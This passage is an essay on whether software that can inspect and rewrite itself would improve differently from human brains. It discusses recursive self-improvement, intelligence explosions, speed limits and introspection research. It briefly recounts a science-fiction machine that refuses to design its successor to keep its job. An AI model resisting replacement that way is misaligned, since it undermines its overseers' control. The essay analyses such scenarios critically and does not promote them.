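# Why a brain cannot inspect or rewrite itself, and whether software that can will improve differently

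## The claim and the terms it needs

Human beings can do far more than they could five thousand years ago, with much the same brains. The gains came from writing, schools, instruments, laboratories, firms and states. A mathematician can learn a better method of proof, but she cannot inspect the neural machinery she uses to prove things and repair its weak points. A program, by contrast, is a stored file, and anyone who has the file can read it, copy it, run it on a faster machine or change it. In principle, the program itself could do the same.

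Since the early 1960s, writers on artificial intelligence have claimed that software could improve the system that does its thinking, while humans improve only their knowledge and tools. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress rest on this claim, usually through two further ideas. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which a system helps make a successor that is better at making the next one. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement whose rounds keep getting faster or larger for a sustained period. If each round yields less than the last, recursive self-improvement runs down instead.

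### Brains, code and weights

A brain works through nerve cells, or neurons. Each has a cell body, branching dendrites that mostly receive signals, and an axon, a fibre that carries signals to other neurons. The junction between one neuron's axon and another's dendrite is a synapse, and much of learning consists of synapses growing stronger or weaker. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) gave round figures of a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses per human in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.

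A computer program consists of code, the instructions that a machine carries out. In ordinary software the code determines the behaviour, and a good enough programmer can work out what the program will do by reading it. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, also has code, but that code mostly describes the layout of a large network of simple arithmetic units, and reading it reveals little about what the network can do. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, roughly as synapse strengths do between neurons in a brain.

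Training produces the weights, so nobody writes them by hand. A procedure called the optimizer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Using the model after training is called inference. The model reads text and writes an answer one token at a time (a token is about three quarters of an English word), while its weights stay fixed. Developers usually wrap the model in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that gives it tools, memory and a loop for working through a task.

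"Software can read and change itself" means different things for different parts of the software. A scaffold is readable text, and a model that can write programs can edit it. A file of weights is just as easy to open, but it contains only numbers, with no explanation of what any of them do.

### From Good's argument to a list of advantages

The British statistician I. J. Good stated the classic form of the claim in two versions. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then, for a little more money, of a baby Newton. Its makers would educate it, teach it "its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He thought science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had.

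The better-known version, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is shorter and leaves out self-knowledge. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

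These steps require the machine to be good at designing machines, but not to look inside itself. A human engineer can likewise design machines without ever having seen her own neurons. Good brings up self-alteration only when he considers a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His argument gives a reason to expect better successors, but no reason to expect each to be much better than the last or to arrive soon after it. His premises therefore do not justify his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

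Yudkowsky made self-access central. He divided any process of improvement into an improver and a content base, the material it works on. In human history the improver is the brain and the content base is culture. New knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, so culture grows ever faster, but the brain has stayed essentially the same. He called this weak self-improvement and applied the term to biological evolution too, since mutation and selection did not themselves improve as they produced smarter animals. In strong self-improvement, a better content base makes a better improver. He knew of no example in nature, so the first would be a *seed AI*, his term for an AI designed to understand and modify itself.

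He gives two reasons why people are limited to the weak sort. The first is that introspection reaches only the top layer of the mind. A person can think about thoughts but not about individual neurons, and has no conscious access to how a memory forms or a skill develops. The second reason, which he offered half in jest, is evolutionary. Only modern humans write programs, and by his figures they have existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is too little time for natural selection to build a complex new faculty such as the ability to reprogram one's own neurons.

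He thought that an early seed AI would be too weak to understand much of itself, that programmers would make nearly all the improvements for a long while, and that one round of self-improvement might not enable another. The economist Robin Hanson later disputed how much the contrast between weak and strong matters.

Sotala (2012) surveyed the idea in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, under headings for hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps such as bias. He noted that access to source code helps a mind improve itself only if it understands its own architecture well enough to know which changes make sense. A mind without that understanding could still experiment by making thousands or millions of copies of itself, altering each one, testing them at length and keeping those that did better. Sotala concluded that nearly all the advantages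 other than hardware and copying depend on how modifiable minds turn out to be, and he left that question open.

The most recent list of digital intelligence's advantages is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how AI might develop from roughly the level of a typical person (AGI, artificial general intelligence) to a level above that of large groups of experts (ASI, artificial superintelligence). The paper traces these advantages to a single fact, that people know an AI's complete description, its code. For a language model, that description has to include the weights, and anyone can copy a hundred billion of these numbers exactly without knowing why they work. The paper's table lists six advantages, all of which grow with more computing power. Self-rewriting is not one of them. The paper treats recursive improvement separately, as one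 of four routes beyond AGI, alongside larger models trained on more data, new kinds of algorithm, and large collectives of AI systems.

| Advantage over a brain | Yudkowsky | Sotala | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Long chains of simple steps, run much faster than neurons allow | Serial power | Internal processing speed |
| More hardware | Adding and absorbing new hardware | Parallel power and memory | Working memory; moving to another computer |
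| Copying | Not a separate item | Copyability | Lossless replication of program and memory |
| Exchange of information | Direct sharing of thoughts, memories and skills | Superior communication; transfer of skills | Input and output speed; sharing of learning experiences |
| Seeing and changing one's own workings | Introspective perception and manipulation | Better algorithms, new mental modules, altered motivation | Not in the table |
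| Repeated self-improvement | Recursive self-enhancement | Recursive self-improvement | A separate route, not in the table |

Only the bottom two rows concern a system that alters itself. Most of the rows above them could apply to a program that has no access to its own code, since a technician can copy it or buy it a faster chip. (Sotala thinks that the transfer of skills also needs minds that are easy to modify, but an outside engineer could modify them.) If AI progress were very fast because companies ran a million copies at high speed, that would be a large difference between brains and software, but it would not show that self-modification matters. The philosopher John Danaher, reviewing Sotala's survey for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, similarly argued that an intelligence explosion requires advantages that feed back into making better machines, not just any advantages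 over people.

### Three things that "discontinuity" can mean

A discontinuity here means a break from how intelligence has improved in the past, and it matters a lot where that break is supposed to be.

The difference may lie in the kind of process. Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement is a claim of this sort, because it concerns whether the improver itself improves. Such a claim could be true and the difference still have little effect. For example, a program that rewrote its own learning procedure would be a new kind of process even if it gained one per cent and then stopped.

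A break in level is a jump from one degree of ability to a much higher one, with little in between. Good had something like this in mind when he answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent. He was guessing that the two levels are close in cost, and this guess does not depend on who designs the machine. Genewein and colleagues doubt that there will be one big step. They think it makes more sense to expect a series of transformations, as AI produces advances in one field after another.

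The remaining possibility is a break in the growth rate. Let *x* stand for capability, on the large assumption that one number can measure it. Under exponential growth, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, so the growth rate *k* is constant and every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with *x*. In the simplest case, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next take four, two, one and so on. These times sum to sixteen years, so the formula reaches infinity at year sixteen. The popular idea of a "singularity" is named after this mathematical one.

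Steep growth alone is therefore not a break in the growth rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. This growth is exponential and continues the past decade's trend. They think recursive improvement could in principle make growth faster than exponential. They also expect shortages and diminishing returns to flatten any such growth into an S-curve long before it approached infinity, and say that nobody knows where the flattening would begin.

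Evidence for one kind of break is not evidence for the others. On Yudkowsky's own account, human culture grew at a runaway pace while the brain stayed the same, so knowledge can accelerate without strong self-improvement. He also declined to infer how fast an AI would improve from the kind of self-improvement it was capable of. He argued that a seed AI would start with a weak improver and might end with a very strong one, so we cannot conclude from human history that its progress would be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later.

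### Who can read a system, and who can change it

The phrase "software can read and alter itself" is also ambiguous. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) offers distinctions that help clarify it. *Internal access* is what a system represents about its own workings. *Internal control* is what it can change in those workings by its own operation. *External access* is what an outside observer or engineer can read or change. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A person who looks at a scan of her own brain learns something about it but gains no means of changing it. An automatic learning rule can change a system that represents neither the rule nor the change, which Koch calls *blind modification*. A modification is *reflexive* when the system's representation of its own workings helps to cause the change, as when someone notices that a study habit is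 failing and replaces it.

Suppose an engineer opens a model's file of weights, alters some of the numbers, and finds that the model now does better at arithmetic. She has changed the model. The model has not changed itself, because the work that produced the change went on in her head and on her workstation. Ordinary training is no different in this respect. The standard update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

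where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss (the formula that scores the model's errors), ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The optimizer computes this and applies it to the model from outside. But draw the line around the model and the optimizer together, and the same update becomes something that the larger system does to itself, blindly.

The label thus depends on the *system boundary*, the line around what counts as the system, which Koch insists that anyone who speaks of self-modification must state. Widening the boundary changes what is being studied but gives the original model no new abilities. It also has to be widened on both sides of a comparison. AI laboratories already use their models to help build the next ones, and a laboratory with its staff, models and data centres may well count as a system that improves itself. So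 may a university that trains its own future professors. Sotala says that humanity has engaged in a limited form of recursive self-improvement through technology and social organization, with the core of the brain unchanged. Comparing a whole laboratory with a single brain lets the choice of boundary decide the result. Good met the same difficulty in 1962, when he remarked that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

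The separate parts of the update formula also show what "improving the thing that does the knowing" might involve. In Koch's terms, the weights are a rule, the optimizer is a mechanism that changes the rule, and the loss is the criterion for which changes count as better. Training changes only the rule. A system that redesigned its own optimizer would change itself at a deeper level, and one that revised its own criterion would go deeper still. Koch finds no uncontroversial artificial example of a system that revises its own criterion, and treats the human cases, such as a lasting change in what a person values, as unproven too. Depth doesn't depend on self-knowledge, since a system could change its mechanism without understanding it. The strong form of the claim requires a change to the mechanism or the criterion, because storing more in the weights is closer to learning.

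From these distinctions Koch draws what he calls the crossed-opacities hypothesis. People can describe their goals, plans and strategies fairly well, though they partly reconstruct the description after the fact, and they can see almost nothing of the machinery underneath. Even a complete connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, would not let a person adjust a chosen synapse in their own brain. Engineers can read and change the weights, code and loss of current AI systems, but it does not follow that the model represents any of these or can act on them. An ordinary language model does not alter its weights during inference; new information in the prompt changes only its temporary state.

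Koch thinks some AI designs could hold a working description of their own mechanisms and use it to change them, but he doesn't present this as a fact about current systems. He therefore stops short of claiming that humans see the top level of their minds while machines see the bottom level of theirs. His paper reports no experiments, and the hypothesis will be hard to test, because decoding information from a model's internal activity shows only that the researcher can find it there, not that the model can. A fair test would compare a person's access to her own workings with a model's access to its own, and would compare the neuroscientist's scanner with the engineer's debugger separately.

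## How fast people and language models think, and in how many steps

Of software's advantages over brains, speed depends least on a system's ability to inspect or change itself. A program runs faster when its owner moves it to a faster chip, but nobody can move a brain to faster neurons.

The time a mind takes to finish a task depends on how long each step takes and on the task's *serial depth*, the number of steps that must be done in order because each needs the previous one's result. Adding workers speeds up only the steps that can be done at the same time. A hundred detectives can search a hundred houses in a morning, but if each house holds the only clue to the next, they will be no faster than one detective.

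### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) is the source of the best-known estimate of human speed, which is that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits a second. A bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer removes when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from 2²⁰, or about a million. In the game Twenty Questions, one player takes a few seconds to think of something, and a good guesser usually finds it. The first player has therefore made a choice worth about 20 bits in a few seconds, which is a rate of 10 bits a second or less.

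Most choices are not equally likely, so the general measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th possible action in the next second. An action that an observer could have predicted with certainty contributes nothing.

Zheng and Meister's main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, each character might seem to carry log₂ 27, or nearly 5 bits. But English is very predictable (after "th", an "e" surprises nobody), and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, put its entropy at only about 1 bit per character. The sum is therefore

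2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister described the same result as a typist being able to produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

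The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task as information and treat the rest as noise, which lets them compare very different activities.

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes (record) | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
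| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorizing the order of a pack of cards (record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

The lamp experiment goes back to the psychologist William Hick in 1952. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how he varied the number of choices and found that reaction time rose linearly with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling of the choices added the same delay. At 5 bits a second, the delay is a fifth of a second per bit.

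These figures span a factor of ten, so "10 bits a second" is best read as an order of magnitude. Some of the spread comes from what the researchers chose to count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a comparison of human speech with animal communication, cites about 39 bits a second for speech when counting sounds but only about 13 when counting words. Zheng and Meister concede that the higher figure includes much of the redundancy of language. At the low end, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that cognitive control, which selects what the mind processes, handles 3 to 4 bits a second. They based this estimate, in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, on how accurately people responded to a stimulus as its uncertainty and viewing time varied.

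The senses take in far more information than people use. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and each eye has some 6 million cones, so the cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Using a round figure of one billion, Zheng and Meister calculate that people use about one bit in every hundred million for the task at hand. They call this ratio the sifting number.

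That ratio is much less certain than the 10 bits, because it depends on where along the visual pathway one measures. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each carries 50 signals a second at 2 bits a signal, the nerve carries 100 million bits a second. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives only a million bits a second for the optic nerve and ten thousand for the layer of the visual cortex where the signals arrive. On those figures, most of the information is discarded before it reaches the cortex, which leaves a thousandfold reduction to explain, from ten thousand bits a second to 10.

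### Objections to the estimate

Slow fingers are probably not the main limit on the typist's speed. Blindfolded cube-solving separates looking from moving, since the player first studies the cube and then solves it without seeing it. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the player took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits a second while the hands had little to do. Players also tend to divide their time about equally between the two phases, which would be odd if the hands were the main limit.

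Zheng and Meister use experiments on kittens to address whether people absorb much more information without being aware of it. The kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Because they moved their heads, the kittens saw angles spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning that change perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good reason to think that this kind of learning absorbs little information, but other kinds might absorb much more.

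Other critics say that the measure leaves out what the body does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals that let people stand and walk, although he thought the argument close to airtight for conscious tasks. Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* also objects to the assumption that 10 bits a second captures everything. Paradromics develops brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) that record from many neurons at once, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its founder, Angle, estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that just describing the body's basic posture would take about 465 bits a second.

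The figures 465 and 10 contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a skilled cube-solver makes only a few high-level choices a second, such as which face to turn next. Each turn then requires finely timed work by many muscles, with corrections from touch and sight, but the low figure leaves this work out because it serves a choice already counted. The low figure also depends on which tasks are included. Zheng and Meister set dancing aside because its throughput is hard to define, and for a dancer posture is the output. The low figure fits best where the result is a string of symbols or a choice from a list, which covers most of the work people do when they design machines.

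People may also feel that they think much faster than they can speak or type. Zheng and Meister regard this as an illusion that arises because a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which makes them all seem present at once. Jiang does not rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, because every existing measurement comes from behaviour, and treats its speed as an empirical question.

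### Neurons and the hundred-step rule

Slow neurons don't explain why human behaviour is slow when speed is measured in bits per second. Neurons communicate mostly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that each carry about 2 bits. An average neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, but this is enough to transmit about 10 bits a second, the same throughput as a whole person with some hundred billion neurons.

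The speed of neurons limits how many steps a brain can take in a given time. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to gather its inputs, fire and pass the signal on. The signal then travels at about one metre a second in the thinnest nerve fibres and about 100 metres a second in the thickest, which have a fatty insulating sheath. At those speeds, crossing ten centimetres of brain takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Light in a glass fibre travels about two million times faster than a signal in the fastest nerve.

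The computer scientist Jerome Feldman drew a well-known conclusion from such figures in the early 1980s, partly in work with Dana Ballard. A person can recognize a face or a word in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds a step, that leaves room for

500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100 steps.

So the brain recognizes a face in about a hundred sequential steps, while computer programs of the time needed millions. Feldman used the rule to argue for networks of many simple units working at once, because a brain that takes so few steps must do a great deal in each one.

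The rule limits the number of steps that can follow one another in a quick act, not the total amount of work. A mathematician who thinks for an hour has time for 720,000 successive steps of 5 milliseconds each, which is enough for deep thought, although a processor takes billions of steps a second.

There is also no sign that evolution was making brains faster. Jiang notes that mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, while rhythms such as those of sleep run at similar frequencies in all mammals. Larger brains may compensate for the longer distances signals travel with a small number of thick, fast fibres. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that the body sets the pace, because muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals and commands to the muscles must arrive within similar windows of time. If he is right, human thought runs at a speed suited to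 moving the body, and a program that only writes text has no such reason to keep to that speed.

### One decision at a time

The senses handle thousands of signals in parallel, but Zheng and Meister describe central thinking as strictly serial. Even chess grandmasters examine lines of play one at a time, though they would gain a lot by examining many at once.

In *Chronometric Evidence for Central Postponement in Temporally Overlapping Tasks* (1989), Harold Pashler and James Johnston had participants respond to the pitch of a tone and then to a letter shown shortly afterwards. The shorter the experimenters made the gap between the tone and the letter, the longer participants took to respond to the letter, even though hearing the tone left their eyes free.

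Divide each task into perceiving (A), choosing a response (B) and carrying it out (C), and suppose that people can choose only one response at a time. If the letter follows the tone after a gap *s*, the time from letter to response should be

RT₂ = max(A₂, A₁ + B₁ − *s*) + B₂ + C₂.

The second choice cannot begin until the participant has perceived the letter and finished the first choice. When the gap is short, the participant perceives the letter while waiting for the first choice to finish, so A₂ drops out of the formula. A faint letter, which takes longer to perceive, should then cause almost no extra delay. A change in the time needed for choosing (B₂) should have the same effect at every gap.

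Pashler and Johnston found that making the letter faint slowed responses much more at long gaps than at short ones. Repeating the previous trial's letter, which makes the choice easier, sped up responses by about the same amount at all gaps. So the queue seems to form when people choose a response, not in the eyes, ears or hands.

"Strictly serial" may be too strong, however. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), Eric Schumacher and colleagues had people practice answering tones aloud and visual signals by hand. After several sessions, some could do both at once with almost no delay. Practice may have let them choose two responses at the same time, or it may have made each choice so short that the two seldom overlapped. The tasks were simple and heavily rehearsed, and nobody has shown that a person can follow two unfamiliar arguments at once.

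Nobody knows why people have this limit. Psychologists often speak of a scarce central resource, but Zheng and Meister can find no good candidate for it. A realistic model of simple decision-making needs only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of copies would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. They mention an evolutionary explanation, which is that the first brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can be in only one place and make only one move at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between senses and behaviour would look much smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

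Faster neurons alone would not remove the limit. An exact simulation of a brain, run a thousand times faster, would still consider one chess move at a time, though it would get through them sooner.

### Layers, tokens and longer chains of thought

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of network made of layers. Each layer combines information from different places in the text and passes the result to the next. The arithmetic within a layer runs in parallel, which suits modern chips, but the layers have to run one after another. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96, and it uses all 96 for each token, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a difficult calculation.

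Ninety-six layers is close to Feldman's hundred steps, but the comparison is rough because a layer contains several operations and is not equivalent to a round of neural firing. Still, it suggests why a single pass through a transformer is more like a glance than a train of thought. The model can recognize a great deal at once but has few sequential steps in which to work things out.

A language model can carry out more steps in sequence by writing. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a result from the last layer can feed back into the first. A single pass through *L* layers allows a chain of only *L* dependent steps, while producing *T* tokens allows a chain of about *T* × *L*. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought, and it helps the model in roughly the way paper helps someone doing long division.

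William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that one pass of a transformer can do no more than a circuit of fixed depth, given a realistic limit on the precision of its numbers. One problem that seems to be too hard for a single pass is finding the final order of five cups after a long list of shuffles. Most complexity theorists believe that no fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can solve it for lists of every length. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle only has to do one easy step at a time.

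*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it can write out before answering. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, the gain is considerably larger. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible computation. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as combining a long series of shuffles. Shallow models did badly when they had to answer at once and much better when they could write out the steps.

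The proofs concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. A large enough model can also handle fairly long lists of shuffles in one pass, though it must fail once the list is long enough. But the proofs show that longer reasoning requires more tokens for a reason that more parallel hardware won't remove.

Some problems have to be solved one step at a time on any machine. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large number N, squaring that remainder, and repeating this a million times. Nobody knows a way to skip ahead without first finding the factors of N, and a million computers would be no faster than one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many problems of practical interest are of this type, including some physical simulations, long sequences of decisions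 and mathematical reasoning. On this view, making models wider or training them on more data is not enough to solve such problems, because the models also need to take more steps in sequence.

The argument relies on a conjecture that nearly all complexity theorists accept but no one has proved, and it concerns exact answers in the hardest cases. Engineers can often use an approximation that can be computed in parallel. Nobody knows how much of scientific research is inherently serial in this sense. When a task is inherently serial, running more copies of the thinker does not shorten it, but making each step faster can.

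### Tokens per second and bits per second

Output speed varies with the model, the hardware and the number of users who share it. In *GPT-5.6*, published in June 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed OpenAI's claim that its new model would run at 750 tokens a second on unusually large chips made by Cerebras. He called this "insanely fast". The figure is not an independent measurement, and capacity was to be limited at first. Ordinary services run at tens to a few hundred tokens a second.

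At three quarters of a word per token, 750 tokens a second is about 560 words a second. The recommended pace for a spoken presentation is 160 words a minute, so the model would produce words about 200 times faster than a lecturer. The gap in serial steps is similar. OpenAI has not said how many layers GPT-5.6 has, but if it has 96, it would run 36,000 layers in sequence in half a second, compared with Feldman's hundred steps for a brain.

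A model's token rate can't be converted into bits and compared with the human figure, because the human figure includes only choices that settle the outcome of a task. A token is four or five characters, so at 1 bit per character, 750 tokens a second would come to more than 3,000 bits a second, some 300 times the typist's rate. But a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at that speed and then answers yes or no takes about 1.3 seconds to deliver at most one bit. By Zheng and Meister's measure that is less than 1 bit a second, because the reasoning tokens are working notes and don't count.

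People also produce few bits per second when they think hard. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 32 possible moves delivers 5 bits in 180 seconds, or about 0.03 bits a second, but that doesn't mean she thinks hundreds of times more slowly than a typist. Bits per second measure how fast choices come out, and tokens per second measure how fast a model writes, including what it writes for its own use. Neither measures how much good thinking goes into each bit or token. A fair comparison measures how long a person and a model each take to reach the same quality of result on the same task. The model's time depends on how many tokens it needs as well as how fast it writes them.

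Machines can beat people on speed in some tasks. Zheng and Meister note that organizers let programs compete against people in the video game StarCraft only at a human rate of actions. But StarCraft players see the result of every action immediately, while laboratory researchers usually have to wait for theirs.

### What a faster thinker gains

Suppose that a research project consists of 60% thinking and 40% waiting for experiments, and that a new researcher thinks 50 times faster. If *w* is the share of time spent waiting and *k* is the gain in thinking speed, the project goes faster by a factor of

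S = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

With *w* = 0.4 and *k* = 50, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/50 = 0.412 of its former time, so it runs about 2.4 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about programs that run only partly in parallel.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
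|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 |

The 40% is an assumption for illustration, and the true share differs greatly between fields. A pure mathematician hardly waits for anything, while a biologist may wait months for mice to age. Delays can also come from people and computers. Genewein and colleagues point out that any cognitive tasks that still require humans would become economic bottlenecks, and AI researchers often wait for computing power.

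The formula also treats the list of experiments as fixed, which is its weakest point. A thinker with 50 times as long to plan might find that half the experiments are unnecessary. Waiting then falls to 0.2 of the project's original length, and the project finishes 4.7 times as fast. Choosing better experiments saves more time here than any further increase in thinking speed, but it requires better judgement, or at least good use of the extra time.

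A much more dramatic argument starts from the same idea of a faster researcher. The philosopher David Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion". As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tells the story, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because human engineers put in two years of work. Now let AI systems of human level do that work. After two years their hardware is twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking takes them one year, and every later round takes half as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at year four:

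2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Chalmers stresses that the speed explosion is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, because the machines could keep getting faster without becoming more intelligent. He does not count speed alone as intelligence. He thinks the two explosions would work well together, for instance if each round also made the machines 10% more intelligent. He accepts that physics would eventually limit the speedups, but doubts that human thinking is anywhere near that limit. The difference in speed between neurons and chips supports his doubt.

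The premise about hardware has held up less well. For about twenty years, most growth in computing power has come from doing more operations in parallel, while the clock rates of ordinary processors have stayed at a few billion cycles a second. Doubling computing power therefore no longer means that a single chain of thought runs twice as fast. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky's article is now marked obsolete and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

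Even if speed could keep doubling, waiting would change the outcome. Building a chip takes more than design: somebody has to make it, test it and often build a factory first. Let 40% of each two-year round be waiting of this kind, which does not shrink when the designers think faster. The successive rounds then last

2.0, 1.4, 1.1, 0.95, 0.88, … years,

and they approach 0.8 years without ever falling below it. No infinity appears at year four or at any later date. After ten years the designers have managed nine doublings, a factor of 512, where the original pace would have given five, a factor of 32. Growth becomes exponential again, at up to two and a half times its old rate.

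That would still be a large increase in the growth rate, but it would happen once and lead to a new steady rate, not a runaway. A runaway requires the waiting time to shrink along with the thinking time. This could happen if faster machines also sped up the factories, or if simulations replaced physical tests. It would have to happen in every round, because any part of the cycle that stays the same length eventually limits how fast the whole cycle can go. If only 1% of the original two years could not be shortened, a doubling would still take at least a week.

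## What people and language models can report about their own minds

A mind can get faster without knowing how it works, but to improve its methods on purpose, it would seem to need at least some idea of what they are. Researchers have looked for this self-knowledge in people and language models in much the same way. They ask the person or model how they made a decision, then compare the answer with evidence of what produced the decision.

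A person has *privileged access* to her own thinking only if she can report on it better than someone who sees the same situation from outside. A correct report is not enough to show this. A driver who says she stopped because the light turned red is probably right, but a passer-by could give the same explanation. Psychologists compared people's reports with those of outsiders long before anyone applied the comparison to language models.

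### Reasons for choices that people never made

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

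In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers hoped that this pair would make them think of Tide. On average, such pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

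Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer these questions by considering what usually causes such behaviour. The answer may feel like introspection, but it comes from common knowledge, so an outsider should do equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Each woman judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected her judgement. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect people's judgements.

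The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Quality judged | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but the observers were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups were about equally wrong about what had affected the judgements of the other three qualities. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

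Nisbett and Wilson's standard has held up better than their evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Shoppers may have denied an effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The correlations also compare group averages, so they can't show whether a particular woman knew what had influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people might do better if interrupted in the middle of a decision or coached in introspection.

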